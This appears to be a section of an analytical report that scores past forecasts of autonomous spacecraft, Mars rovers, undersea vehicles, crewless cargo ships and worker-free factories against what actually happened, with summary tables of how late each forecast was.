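A driver at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's Mars rovers, would see a rock ahead only in an old picture, and a command to brake would take another 12.5 minutes to reach the rover. This one-way delay ranges from about 3 to 22 minutes as the planets move. Contact is also intermittent because rovers send most of their data through orbiters that pass overhead only a few times a day. Heer (1978), in *The Role of Robots and Automation in Space*, reported an estimate that a Mars rover would be active only 4% of the time if it had to wait for instructions after each move, but at least 80%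 of the time with adequate robot technology.

Distances in collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) give a rough idea of how much signal delay slows driving. The last two Apollo astronauts drove 35.7 km on the Moon during a three-day stay in December 1972. The following year, Soviet operators on Earth steered the Lunokhod 2 rover 39 km across the Moon in under five months, with a signal delay of just over a second each way. On Mars, NASA's Opportunity rover took almost 15 years to cover 45 km, although it often stopped to study rocks.

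Owners of uncrewed spacecraft are cautious about letting them act alone, even though no crew is at risk, because nobody can go and pull a stuck rover out of the sand. Heer attributed some of NASA's slowness in adopting new computers to a demand for flawless missions, "often for political reasons".

Spacecraft have to land on Mars without human help because of the signal delay. Perseverance took about seven minutes to descend through the Martian atmosphere in February 2021, when a signal needed more than eleven minutes to reach Earth. It compared camera images with a stored map and picked a safe landing spot by itself. The landing passes the test of unassisted service, since nobody on Earth could have intervened during the descent, and nine of NASA's ten attempts to land on Mars have succeeded. However, a landing is short and engineers prepare for it for years. Once on the surface, a rover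 in difficulty can usually stop and wait for advice, so there is much less need to make it fully autonomous.

### Crewed spacecraft

Soviet engineers designed Vostok, the first crewed spacecraft, to fly automatically because they did not know whether a person could function in weightlessness. Before Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, they locked the manual controls and put the unlocking code in a sealed envelope on board. Gagarin never needed to take over. NASA's Mercury capsule could also fly without a pilot, and a chimpanzee orbited the Earth in one in November 1961. The astronauts wanted more control, which proved useful. John Glenn steered by hand for much of his flight in February 1962 after a thruster problem, and Gordon Cooper had to fly his return by hand in May 1963 because electrical faults had disabled the automatic system.

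For the last few hundred feet of a Moon landing, the Apollo computer originally offered three programs. One would bring the craft straight down automatically. Another left everything to the pilot, including the throttle, but NASA abandoned it before Apollo 11 because simulations showed the workload was too high. Every crew landed with the third, in which the commander and the computer shared the work. The commander tilted the craft with a hand controller to move it across the surface, and each click of a switch changed the rate of descent by one foot per second. The computer worked the engine and thrusters to produce the motion he commanded. NASA eventually deleted the other two programs to free memory.

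Mindell writes in *Digital Apollo* that in each of the six Apollo Moon landings, the commander took control from the computer and landed with a hand on the stick. The National Space Society's review of the book points out that the computer flew the landings that people called manual. Both descriptions are right, but the landings don't count as a demonstration of full autonomy, because a person was steering. A computer could have landed the spacecraft alone, since five uncrewed Surveyor probes had landed softly on the Moon by January 1968. But the computer could not detect boulders, and Neil Armstrong had to fly past a field of them to find a clear spot. Mindell later drew on cases like this for a general argument about human control in *Our Robots, Ourselves*.

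Whether a winged spacecraft lands itself can depend more on having a pilot aboard than on what the technology can do. The Soviet shuttle Buran orbited the Earth twice on 15 November 1988 and landed on a runway with nobody on board. The flight demonstrated that automatic landing worked, but Buran never flew again. NASA's Space Shuttle also had an automatic landing system, yet its commanders took over for the final approach on every flight. The X-37B, a small American military spaceplane that carries no crew, has landed itself regularly since 2010.

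Docking is now largely automatic, even with people on board. Two uncrewed Soviet craft docked automatically in October 1967, and Russian Progress cargo ships have done so routinely since 1978. SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which has carried astronauts to the International Space Station since 2020, normally docks autonomously under the supervision of its crew and ground controllers. A human backup isn't always safer. In June 1997, a cosmonaut steering a Progress by remote control during a test hit the Mir station and punctured one of its modules.

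### What NASA expected by 2000

In 1977 and 1978, the astronomer Carl Sagan chaired a group that studied what machine intelligence could do for NASA. Its members included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level scale of automation. The group's executive summary, *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1979), projected that by 2000 advanced automation would let a spacecraft perform 100 times as many elementary functions between commands from the ground, cut the cost of generating those commands to a quarter, and make a typical operation 100 to 1,000 times cheaper. It also cited a JPL estimate that NASA could save $1.5 billion a year by 2000, about a third of the agency's budget at the time.

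The projections for functions and costs had already appeared in Heer's paper. Heer organised the Sagan group, so the two documents should count as one forecast.

None of these figures can be scored properly. Nobody counted "elementary functions", and the $1.5 billion saving depended on "serious implementation" of machine intelligence. The group added that the true saving might be several times smaller or larger. Staffing offers a rough check on the costs. Heer recorded that the Viking mission to Mars at times needed several hundred people, who had to define major changes about 16 days ahead. The Perseverance team plans each day's work, a great improvement. But its robotic operations group alone has had up to 60 engineers, whereas a hundredfold cut in Viking's staff would have left only a handful of people. The cost of each operation may still have fallen a lot, since a rover does far more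 than a stationary lander.

Heer, writing about missions for the 1980s and 1990s, expected a Mars rover to travel about 1,000 km in two years. All of NASA's Mars rovers together have driven about 136 km. Poor navigation explains only part of the gap, since even perfect self-driving software would not let Perseverance drive 1,000 km in two years. It covers about 93 metres an hour when it drives itself, so that distance would take 10,800 hours, or nearly 15 hours of driving every day. It has averaged about 16 minutes of driving per Martian day, because it also has to drill, take measurements, save power and park before dark.

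The Sagan group's cautious forecasts were more accurate. It thought automated construction in orbit and mining on the Moon or asteroids were "probably at least a decade" away, and nobody has mined either yet. It also warned that its projections might fail because missions take five to ten years to prepare and managers prefer a computer that has already flown. The Perseverance rover still runs on a radiation-hardened version of a 1997 desktop processor. The group gave no date for its claim that robots would "largely supplant the need for manned missions." Only robots have explored beyond the Moon, but crews began living on the International Space Station in 2000.

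A 1980 NASA summer study went further, proposing four missions that included an autonomous explorer and a lunar factory that would build copies of itself. Accounts of the study give different dates. The abstract of *Advanced automation for space missions* discusses the technology needed to make the missions feasible by the end of the century. A chapter of the study, *Technology Assessment of Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, refers to programmes for 2000–2010, and Freitas (1981), in *Report On The NASA/ASEE 1980 Summer Study On Advanced Automation*, gives a horizon of 25 to 50 years. Nobody has built such a factory, so the forecast has failed if it was due in 2000, but the longest horizon runs to 2030.

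Signal delay was one argument for autonomy, and labour was another. *Space Robotics* (Korf, 1982) found remotely controlled machines unsatisfactory for the missions of 1980–2000, partly because of the human labour they would need. NASA nevertheless chose remote control for its space station. Congress had required the agency to spend a significant part of the station's funding on new automation and robotics. The main product was to be the Flight Telerobotic Servicer, a two-armed robot that would help assemble the station in the mid-1990s, but NASA cancelled it in 1991. Astronauts assembled the station on more than a hundred spacewalks, with the help of a large robotic arm that people controlled. People also control Canada's Dextre, a two-armed robot comparable to the Servicer, which arrived in 2008.

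### Software that plans its own work

In May 1999, Remote Agent became the first software to plan and run a spacecraft's activities. It controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for parts of several days. Controllers usually send a probe a long list of timed commands. They gave Remote Agent goals instead, such as taking navigation pictures and running the engine for a certain time. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, and a second program carried it out. A third compared sensor readings with a model of the probe to identify failed parts.

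On the second day, Remote Agent did not switch off the engine on schedule because one of its processes was waiting for a signal that never came. The team ended that run and started a shorter one on 21 May, in which Remote Agent dealt correctly with several simulated faults, including a stuck thruster valve. The demonstration succeeded, though the earlier failure showed why people were monitoring it. NASA had originally planned for Remote Agent to run the whole mission, but reduced its role to an experiment before launch.

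Regular use began with Earth Observing-1, a satellite that NASA had launched in 2000. From 2004, its onboard software checked images for signs of eruptions, floods and changes in ice, then rearranged the schedule to take more images. Without the software, people on the ground would have had to notice an event in the transmitted images before scheduling a follow-up. The system stayed in use until the satellite retired in 2017, and NASA credited it with saving about $1 million a year. It passed the test of restricted service four years after the date of the Sagan group's projections, but only for the narrow job of choosing follow-up images, as people still decided which places and events mattered.

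### Self-driving on Mars

Rovers have had some ability to avoid obstacles since Sojourner, which drove about 100 metres in 1997. For the next two decades they seldom used it, because stopping to process images made driving very slow. Perseverance has a second computer and a chip for processing images, so it can assess the ground while it moves.

| Rover | Years of driving | Distance by October 2026 | Share driven autonomously |
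|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit | 2004–2010 | 7.7 km | About 5% |
| Opportunity | 2004–2018 | 45.2 km | About 5% |
| Curiosity | Since 2012 | About 38 km | 6.2% |
| Perseverance | Since 2021 | 45.2 km | 75% or 90%, depending on the definition |

The figure for Curiosity comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). On 11 October 2026, Perseverance passed Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026).

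Up to December 2025, Perseverance covered 75% of its distance in the mode that lets it steer around obstacles, a large advance on the earlier 6%. It covered another 23% in a mode that simply follows the path sent from Earth. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives this breakdown, but also repeats the figure found in most accounts, that the rover has driven about 90% of its distance autonomously. The 90% figure probably includes stretches where the software checked the ground but could not choose the route. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) supports this reading because it reports that the self-driving system "evaluated" 88% of the first 17.7 km.

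Perseverance's operating limits can still rule out self-driving for weeks. The rover could not drive itself between 20 March and 24 May 2024 because the ground was too steep or too rocky. Engineers had limited self-driving to slopes of 16 degrees or less, based on how a test model of Curiosity had performed in sand on Earth. That limit had allowed nearly all the driving on the crater floor. The engineers later allowed steeper slopes and sent up revised software in August 2025.

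In February 2026, Perseverance began locating itself on a map, another task previously done by people. A rover's estimate of its position gets worse as it drives, which limits how far a team will let it go on one plan. After a 159-metre drive, Perseverance corrected its estimate by matching its photographs to a map made from orbit. It ran the calculation on a commercial chip that had originally supported the Ingenuity helicopter and is more than 20 times as fast as the rover's main processors. Radiation can damage such chips, and this one has faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts an answer only if two runs agree.

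NASA has also tried automating the planners' work on Earth. For 28 years, people had chosen the waypoints for rover drives, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For two Perseverance drives in December 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude chose them instead, using orbital images and data on slopes. Before sending the resulting commands, JPL's engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. JPL describes the route as planned without input from human route planners. That is true of the waypoints, but people still approved the commands, so this was supervised autonomy, at about level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The rover's own software still had to avoid the rocks along the way.

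### What stayed with people on the ground

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) reports that engineers plan each day in detail, but the rover is on its own once it starts to drive.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| How to steer around rocks | Rover, if the day's plan allows it |
| How far the wheels have slipped | Rover |
| Where the rover is on the map | People; the rover in tests since February 2026 |
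| Which waypoints to drive through | People; Claude for two drives, with checks |
| Where sand makes driving dangerous | People |
| How steep a slope to attempt | People |
| Which rocks to drill and what risk to accept | People |

Human planners mark sandy areas as forbidden zones because the self-driving system recognises hazards by their shape. NASA explains that it detects large rocks and steep slopes but not sand. The planners also decide when to relax a safety rule. In late 2024, Perseverance kept stopping on ground so featureless that its cameras could not measure its progress. The planners judged that the ground was firm, turned off the rule that caused the stops and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres.

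Some of these choices depend on what the scientists want. In March 2025, the scientists wanted to grind into a rock that was rougher than the guidelines allowed, and the team accepted the risk. The drill slipped and the attempt failed. Four months later, the team tried a rock so small that it moved under the drill, but still got a usable patch. A machine could estimate the chance of slipping, but someone would still have to tell it how much the science was worth.

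Perseverance's driving meets the test of restricted service, with people on call who take hours or days to answer. The rover can work for a few days on one plan, and in early 2022 it drove 510 metres over three Martian days without intervention. But its driving does not meet the test of unassisted service. Maimone and colleagues report that the team suspended operations for twelve days when a wildfire closed JPL in January 2025.

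However, the number of people can fall. About half of the robotic operations team, 25 people, left between September 2024 and December 2025, and NASA replaced only 40% of them because of budget cuts. In the same period, Perseverance set a one-day driving record of 412 metres. Self-driving probably helped the team cope with the losses, but the cuts were not made to test autonomy, and delays in testing new software suggest that the smaller team was stretched.

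### The forecasts in one table

The table uses the same rules as the one for road vehicles. It leaves out Vostok, Mercury, Apollo and Buran because those were designs rather than dated forecasts. It also leaves out Remote Agent and the rovers' software, which engineers built without making famous predictions, so it understates how successful autonomous spacecraft have been.

| Forecaster | Made | Due | Event | Test | Outcome | Years late |
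|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heer and the Sagan group | 1978–79 | 2000 | 100 times as many functions between commands | None | Nobody kept count | Cannot be scored |
| Same forecast | 1978–79 | 2000 | Typical operation 100 to 1,000 times cheaper | None | No comparable cost figures | Cannot be scored |
| JPL, cited by the Sagan group | 1979 | 2000 | $1.5 billion saved each year | None | Depended on NASA's commitment | Cannot be scored |
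| Sagan group | 1979 | No earlier than about 1989 | Automated mining on the Moon or asteroids | Not specified | No mining yet | Forecast held |
| Heer | 1978 | About 2000 | Mars rover drives 1,000 km in two years | Restricted service | Missed; the record is 45 km in over five years | Open, 26 |
| NASA summer study | 1980 | 2000, on the earliest reading | Self-copying lunar factory becomes feasible | Demonstration | Nobody has built one | Open, 26 |
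| Same study, as dated by Freitas | 1980 | 2030, on the latest reading | Same event | Demonstration | Nobody has built one | Not yet due |
| NASA | Late 1980s | Mid-1990s | Two-armed robot helps to assemble the space station | None; remote control was enough | Cancelled in 1991; Canada's Dextre arrived in 2008 | About 12 |

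## Forecasts of autonomous undersea vehicles and ships and what happened

Undersea vehicles have mapped the seabed and measured the ocean without anyone steering them since the 1990s, and people who forecast only that were roughly right. Navies and shipping companies promised vehicles that could do harder tasks, and most of these arrived years late. The best-known cargo ship designed to sail without a crew has not yet done so.

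### Working under water

Radio waves fade within a few metres of seawater, so people can reach a submerged vehicle only by cable or by sound. Sound carries a long way under water, but it takes almost seven seconds to cover 10 km and can carry little data. Curtin, Bellingham and colleagues, in *Autonomous Oceanographic Sampling Networks* (1993), put the best acoustic modems of the time at 10,000 bits per second over that distance. A one-megabyte photograph would have taken more than 13 minutes:

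8,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000 bits per second = 800 seconds

Satellite positioning doesn't work under water. A submerged vehicle must estimate its position from its speed and heading or from acoustic beacons. Without beacons, the error grows as the vehicle travels.

Batteries limit how far a vehicle can go and how fast. The energy it needs for each kilometre has two parts:

energy per kilometre = *a* × speed² + hotel load ÷ speed

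The constant *a* depends on the vehicle's size, shape and propeller. The hotel load is the power that computers and sensors draw whether or not the vehicle is moving. Doubling the speed quadruples the propulsion energy used per kilometre and halves the energy used by the hotel load, so most long-range vehicles are slow and carry low-power electronics.

Engineers have dealt with these constraints in four ways.

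| Vehicle | Link to the surface | Who steers | Usual time under water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed submersible | Acoustic | Pilot on board | Hours |
| Remotely operated vehicle | Cable for power, video and commands | Pilot on the ship | Hours to days |
| Autonomous underwater vehicle | Acoustic, or none | Onboard software | Hours to days |
| Glider | Satellite, when it surfaces | Onboard software, between points that people set | Weeks to months |

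A cable removes the limits on power and data, so a remotely operated vehicle needs hardly any autonomy. Mindell (2015), in *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*, describes Jason, a tethered vehicle he worked on at Woods Hole. Even Jason's automatic depth control ran on a computer aboard the ship. A pilot flew the vehicle, an engineer watched its systems and ran the cable winch, a navigator moved the ship to match, and the chief scientist sat behind the pilot and directed the dive.

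### The ocean network of 1993

Curtin worked for the US Office of Naval Research, and his co-authors built undersea vehicles and modems. They wanted to measure ocean fronts, where water masses meet and conditions change within hours. In their example, a front covers 500 square km, the survey must finish in six hours, and no point may be more than 0.5 km from a vehicle's track. The required speed is:

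500 ÷ (2 × 0.5 × 6) ≈ 83 km per hour

No small battery-powered vehicle can go that fast, but twenty of them could share the work at about 4 km per hour each. The team therefore proposed a network of cheap vehicles that would recharge at moored docks and change course as data came in.

The proposal gave a date for only one forecast, a trial under Arctic ice in spring 1994. One of its vehicles, Odyssey, dived beneath the Beaufort Sea ice that March, on schedule. The proposal set no deadline for its larger idea. In August 2006, software coordinated a group of gliders in Monterey Bay for more than three weeks. Curtin and Bellingham's *Progress toward autonomous ocean sampling networks* (2009) listed automated control of several mobile sensors for weeks as a major milestone.

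Battery-powered gliders did better than the 1993 team projected. A glider moves without a propeller by making itself slightly heavier or lighter than the water around it, and its wings turn the sinking and rising into forward motion. The team thought a battery-powered glider could last 40 days and travel 800 km. In 2009, a glider from Rutgers University crossed the Atlantic in 221 days, covering about 7,400 km. The team also thought a glider drawing its energy from the temperature difference between warm and cold water could travel 40,000 km in five years, but that hasn't happened yet. In October 2025, a glider called Redwing set out to circle the world in about five years, with planned stops for servicing.

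The oceanographer Henry Stommel had been bolder in a 1989 essay, written as if from 2021, that described a thousand gliders patrolling the world's oceans. Like GM's musical about 1976, the essay was fiction, so it should not count toward a base rate. Oceanographers did get worldwide measurements well before 2021, but from thousands of simpler floats that drift with the current.

### Surveys and the people behind them

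A glider surfaces every few hours, fixes its position, sends data by satellite and collects any new instructions. Pilots on shore choose its route, steer it clear of strong currents and decide what to do when something leaks, but they don't have to watch it while it is underwater. Gliders therefore meet the test for restricted service, and have done so for about two decades.

In 2018, the company Ocean Infinity used up to eight autonomous underwater vehicles from one ship to search the seabed for the missing airliner MH370. They covered about 112,000 square km in roughly four months. An earlier search, which mostly used towed equipment, took more than two years to cover 120,000 square km. Neither search found the aircraft. The ship's crew launched, recovered and recharged every vehicle and copied its data, and analysts checked the sonar images for wreckage.

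A single dive under an ice shelf can pass the test of unassisted service, as a Mars landing can. In 2022, the University of Gothenburg's vehicle Ran travelled as far as 17 km into the cavity beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in Antarctica. It did not return from another dive under the ice in January 2024.

### Tethered vehicles kept their jobs

In *Equipped with More Capability Than Ever*, Kongsberg, a Norwegian company that makes untethered vehicles, describes tethered machines replacing crewed submersibles and then giving way to "truly autonomous" ones. People who expected this succession seldom said when it would happen, so few of their forecasts can be checked.

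The opposite forecast has held up. In 1996, the National Academies expected tethered vehicles to remain the main ones used for commercial work, with untethered ones growing in surveys and environmental monitoring. In 2015, the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Advances Needed to Untether AUVs From Support Vessels* reported that untethered vehicles still could not compete with tethered ones, which were standard equipment on most offshore projects. The consultancy Westwood admits that untethered vehicles were used less in offshore wind than it had forecast.

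Cutting the cable would save a lot of money, so cost doesn't explain this. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, a tethered work vehicle needs a team of pilots and technicians on board and a ship that can hold its position precisely, while an untethered one can work from a much smaller vessel. But turning a valve takes power and constant correction, and the cable supplies both. In Offshore Engineer's *Going deep, but still some way to go*, the contractor Subsea 7 describes its untethered inspection vehicle as learning in four stages, to "see", "sense", "touch" and finally "do", of which it had reached only the first two. According to the article, the vehicle isn't expected to replace tethered ones, which never entirely replaced divers either.

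### The US Navy's three plans

In 1994, Congress wanted a vehicle that could secretly find mines ahead of a landing. The US Navy's *Unmanned Undersea Vehicle Program* promised a stopgap by the end of September 1997. A submarine would launch and recover the vehicle, and a Navy team aboard the submarine would operate it. The system finished testing in May 1999, about 20 months late. It did not meet any criterion for full autonomy, but the plan had not required it to.

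Its successor was supposed to be in operation by fiscal year 2003. *The Navy Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (UUV) Master Plan* (US Navy, 2000) still gave that date. In January 2006 a test vehicle navigated back to the submarine USS Scranton and docked, but the Navy later dropped the programme. It was 2025 before the Navy reported that a deployed submarine, USS Delaware, had launched and recovered a smaller vehicle through a torpedo tube.

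The 2000 plan was at least two decades out on a date, but it was better at judging which jobs would be hard. It listed 18 tasks and rated the risk that the necessary autonomy would not be ready for a near-term purchase. It rated the risk low for eight tasks, including all three kinds of ocean survey, and moderate for seven. The risk was significant for handling objects on the seabed, classifying an enemy submarine and trailing one. Untethered vehicles now do surveys routinely, while the offshore industry kept using tethered vehicles to handle objects.

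They also described vehicles that would "sense, track, identify, target, and destroy an enemy" with no human help, and said these were "perhaps 50 years" away, which would be around 2050.

*The Navy Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (UUV) Master Plan* (2004) recommended four sizes of vehicle for the US Navy, from under 100 pounds to about 20,000 pounds. According to MarineLink, the Navy meant to develop them over the next 10 to 15 years. For years it has used small vehicles to hunt mines. It launched a prototype of a large vehicle, Snakehead, in February 2022 and moved to cancel the programme in its next budget. The forecast was partly right, though the Navy could meet a plan to "develop" vehicles without putting them into service.

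### Orca and Ghost Shark

The US Navy ordered Orca, a submarine drone about 26 metres long, from Boeing in 2019 to meet an urgent need for laying mines. Boeing was to deliver the first in December 2020 and the fifth by the end of 2022. In September 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, reported that the project was at least three years late and at least $242 million, or 64%, over its original cost estimate. Boeing's first delivery, in December 2023, was a test vehicle.

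Boeing already had a similar vehicle, Echo Voyager, which had been to sea, so the Navy was buying something close to a proven design. GAO criticised the Navy for not requiring Boeing to show that it was ready to build the new vehicle. Most of the problems GAO described were in manufacturing and management. This matters for a base rate because a forecast of autonomy can fail even if the software would have worked.

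Australia's Ghost Shark project went much better. In 2022, the Australian government and the defence company Anduril agreed to share the cost of three large undersea drones, to be built within three years. Anduril showed the first in April 2024, a year early, and in September 2025 the government ordered a fleet for A$1.7 billion. Anduril had invested its own money and had more freedom over the design, which may explain some of the difference, but two projects are too few to tell. Delivery dates also don't measure how long either vehicle can operate without instructions.

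### Cargo ships without crews

Rolls-Royce made the best-known forecasts about crewless ships. Its head of marine innovation, Oskar Levander, told the World Economic Forum (2016) that a remote-controlled ship would be in commercial use by the end of the decade. In *Autonomous ships* (2016), the company said it hoped for a remotely operated vessel in international waters by 2025 and that autonomous ocean-going vessels would be "a common sight" in 2030, but the brochure's timeline put autonomous ocean-going ships at 2035.

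In December 2018, Rolls-Royce demonstrated the Finnish ferry Falco, which sailed and docked by itself with people on board. Rolls-Royce sold its commercial marine business to Kongsberg the following year. By 2020, companies were operating small survey boats by remote control, but these were only a few metres long, and few people would call them ships.

A better candidate is Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that inspects the seabed with no crew aboard. Kongsberg says remote pilots operate it hundreds of kilometres offshore and have occasionally lost connection because seagulls had nested on its satellite antennas. It began work in about 2025, so the forecast for 2020 was roughly five years too early and the one for 2025 was about right. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, says the vessel cuts crew requirements by 75%,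 which leaves a quarter of the people working ashore.

Cargo ships are further behind. In May 2017, Kongsberg and the fertiliser company Yara announced the Yara Birkeland, an electric ship that would carry containers from Yara's factory along the Norwegian coast. They planned to run it with a crew from late 2018, switch to remote operation in 2019 and have it able to sail autonomously from 2020. By August 2018, Kongsberg had moved the date for autonomy to 2022. The ship made its maiden voyage in November 2021 and began commercial work the next spring. In late 2023, its project leader was aiming for autonomy within two years, according to Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning*. In the six and a half years after the announcement, the predicted wait for autonomy had fallen from about three and a half years to two.

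In March 2023 the ship completed its first autonomous voyage under human supervision. Yara reports that it can leave the quay, sail the 11 nautical miles to the port of Brevik and dock while a navigator watches, which is about level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At the time of that report, three crew members were still aboard and people still tied the ship up by hand. Yara had planned to finish a two-year trial by the end of 2024 but now expected to be close to finishing in early 2026. Its project staff blamed the delay on the technology, which took longer than planned to make robust, and on the lack of regulations for the ship to meet. They also said that publicity made up for the ship's very long payback period, which suggests that a company can benefit from announcing an autonomous ship even if it misses the date.

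By mid-2026, three ships in Norway were sailing without a chief engineer on board, according to SINTEF. One engineer oversees all three from a centre ashore. The operators still need approval to move the navigator, and then the captain, ashore. Another electric ship, Marit, was built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard but carries two people while it waits for final approval. This fits Mindell's observation, in Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017), that autonomous systems tend to become less autonomous in real use, although the operators here are removing people one post at a time.

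SINTEF's project has also tested having one shore crew watch several ships. The screens show only the most important information until a ship has a problem, and then they show the crew everything. If several ships need help at once, another crew takes over some of them. An operator therefore needs spare staff for such times, as Waymo found when the traffic lights failed in San Francisco.

### The international code

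In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The agency expects to draft a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, though The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) suggests the code could become mandatory as early as 2028. Rolls-Royce hoped autonomous ships would be common by 2030, which is before IMO expects the binding rules to take effect. Countries can still approve ships before then, and the Chinese container ship Zhi Fei has completed what The Maritime Executive calls the first fully autonomous cargo voyage from end to end.

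Under the code, a ship's master keeps overall responsibility but need not be on board. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, finds a contradiction in an advanced draft, which defines an autonomous ship by the absence of human intervention but requires human oversight and a minimum number of staff. The draft applies to autonomous ships even if they carry a crew, so the label "autonomous ship" is no better for settling forecasts than "Level 4" is for cars.

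### The forecasts in one table

The rules are the same as for road vehicles. The table leaves out forecasts without dates, such as those of the five-year glider and the continued use of tethered vehicles. It also leaves out the later revisions of the Yara Birkeland's schedule.

| Forecaster | Made | Due | Event | Test | Outcome | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curtin and colleagues | 1993 | Spring 1994 | Small untethered vehicle works under Arctic ice | Demonstration | Beaufort Sea, March 1994 | On time |
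| US Navy | 1994 | September 1997 | Stopgap mine-hunting vehicle | None; people ran it | Finished testing in May 1999 | 2 |
| US Navy | 1994 | 2003 | Improved mine-hunting vehicle for submarines | Not specified | Dropped; a submarine deployed with a smaller vehicle in 2025 | At least 21 |
| US Navy | 2000 | About 2050 | Vehicles find and destroy an enemy by themselves | Not specified | None so far | Not yet due |
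| US Navy | 2004 | 2019 | Four sizes of vehicle developed | None | Small vehicles in use; large programme cut | Partly met |
| Rolls-Royce | 2016 | 2020 | Remote-controlled ship in commercial use | None; remote control was enough | Reach Remote 1, about 2025 | About 5 |
| Rolls-Royce | 2016 | 2025 | Remotely operated vessel in international waters | None; remote control was enough | Reach Remote 1, about 2025 | About on time |
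| Rolls-Royce | 2016 | 2030 | Autonomous ocean-going ships are common | Restricted service | None in regular crewless service | Not yet due |
| Yara and Kongsberg | 2017 | 2020 | Container ship sails itself | Restricted service | Supervised voyages since 2023 | Open, 6 |
| Boeing, for the US Navy | 2019 | December 2020 | First Orca delivered | None | Test vehicle, December 2023 | 3 |
| Anduril and Australia | 2022 | 2025 | First Ghost Shark delivered | None | April 2024 | 1 early |

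## Forecasts of factories without workers and what happened

Some factories have run machines overnight with nobody present since the early 1980s, but most forecasts of whole plants without workers have been decades too early. Many came from surveys in which production engineers gave dates for defined events, so they are better evidence than most company promises.

### What "lights-out" production means

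In lights-out production, machines make goods with nobody on the factory floor, so the lights can stay off. People also call such a plant a dark factory. Neither term specifies how much of the work has to happen without people.

| Scope | What the machines do alone | What people may still do |
|---|---|---|
| One machine overnight | Process the parts that somebody loaded in the evening | Loading, setting up, unloading, inspection |
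| One production line | Every step from raw part to product | Deliveries, repairs, changeovers to another product |
| A whole plant | All production, deliveries, repairs and changeovers | Product design and sales |

The number of workers reported for a factory can vary widely depending on how much of the factory is included. Descriptions of Philips's razor factory at Drachten in the Netherlands often mention 128 robots and only nine people, who check quality at the end of the lines. In 2012, the New York Times reported several dozen workers per shift in the whole plant. Both figures can be right, but only the figure for the whole plant is relevant to a forecast about factories without workers.

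A machine meets the test of restricted service if it regularly works through the night and alerts a technician when a part jams. If there is nobody to alert and a jam stops production until morning, the machine meets the test of unassisted service for that night's job. Someone who loads metal blanks in the evening doesn't count against either result, because loading is not part of the overnight job. That person would count against a claim that the whole plant runs itself, since the plant's job includes loading.

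Manufacturers wanted unattended production partly because they could get far more out of the machines they already owned by running them after workers went home. *Future Trends in Factory Automation* (Ayres, 1989) reports that in a typical workshop making small batches, holidays and unused evening and night shifts took up 78% of the year, and the machines spent only 6% of the year cutting metal.

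### The automatic factory from 1946 to 1965

Highly automatic factories existed before the forecasts. According to *Automated manufacturing planning*, the consultant John Diebold suggested that a flour mill built near Philadelphia in 1784 may have been the first. In the 1950s, Time described a 30-year-old plant in Milwaukee where 75 men operated a machine that made 10,000 car frames a day. A forecast of "the automatic factory" therefore needs to specify what the factory will make and how many people may still work there.

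In "Machines Without Men" (*Fortune*, November 1946), the Canadians Eric Leaver and J. J. Brown proposed a factory of general-purpose machines that would follow recorded instructions. They thought most of the necessary devices already existed. Diebold's book *Automation* (1952) argued that companies would have to redesign their products and processes, not just add controls to old machines. *Time*'s "The Brain Builders" reported that businessmen imagined a computer running a plant from the production line to packing and shipping. None of these early forecasts gave a year by which such a factory would exist, so they can't be scored.

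In 1960, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, expected that it would be technically possible to replace people in every function in an organisation in much less than 25 years. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that a person can do. Both statements point to 1985 and should count as one forecast. The forecast was for unrestricted autonomy in every job at once, and it failed by a wide margin.

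Simon was much better at predicting which work people would keep. He was forecasting what machines would be able to do, but he expected people in 1985 to have roughly the same range of occupations as before. He thought people would keep their advantage longest in work that required flexible handling of rough, irregular surroundings, which fairly describes the factory jobs that robots still do badly.

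### What production engineers expected

In 1971, M. Eugene Merchant of the machine-tool company Cincinnati Milacron published a survey by CIRP, the international academy of production engineers. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see the group's answers and then revise their own. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, quotes Merchant's later summary, which reported good agreement on 94 events. Of these, 24 pointed to a computer-run automatic factory well before 2000. Merchant singled out three events and gave the panel's median date for each:

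- **1980:** wide use of software that automates and optimises every step in making a part
- **1985:** complete plants running automatically under a central computer
- **1990:** more than half of new machine tools belonging to computer-controlled systems that pass parts between machines, instead of working alone

The panel was wrong about all three dates. Ayres found that software for designing parts and software for making them were still largely separate in the late 1980s, so no common system covered every step. The 1990 forecast described what engineers call flexible manufacturing systems. Only about 250 of these existed worldwide at the start of 1985, 46 of them in the United States. Manufacturers still buy most machine tools for standalone use.

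The forecast for 1985 is harder to score because "complete plants" could mean one plant with a narrow product or plants in general. No complete plant was running itself that year. If one plant with a narrow product is enough, a few recent Chinese factories probably qualify, about four decades late. If repairs and changeovers must also be automated, the forecast has not yet come true.

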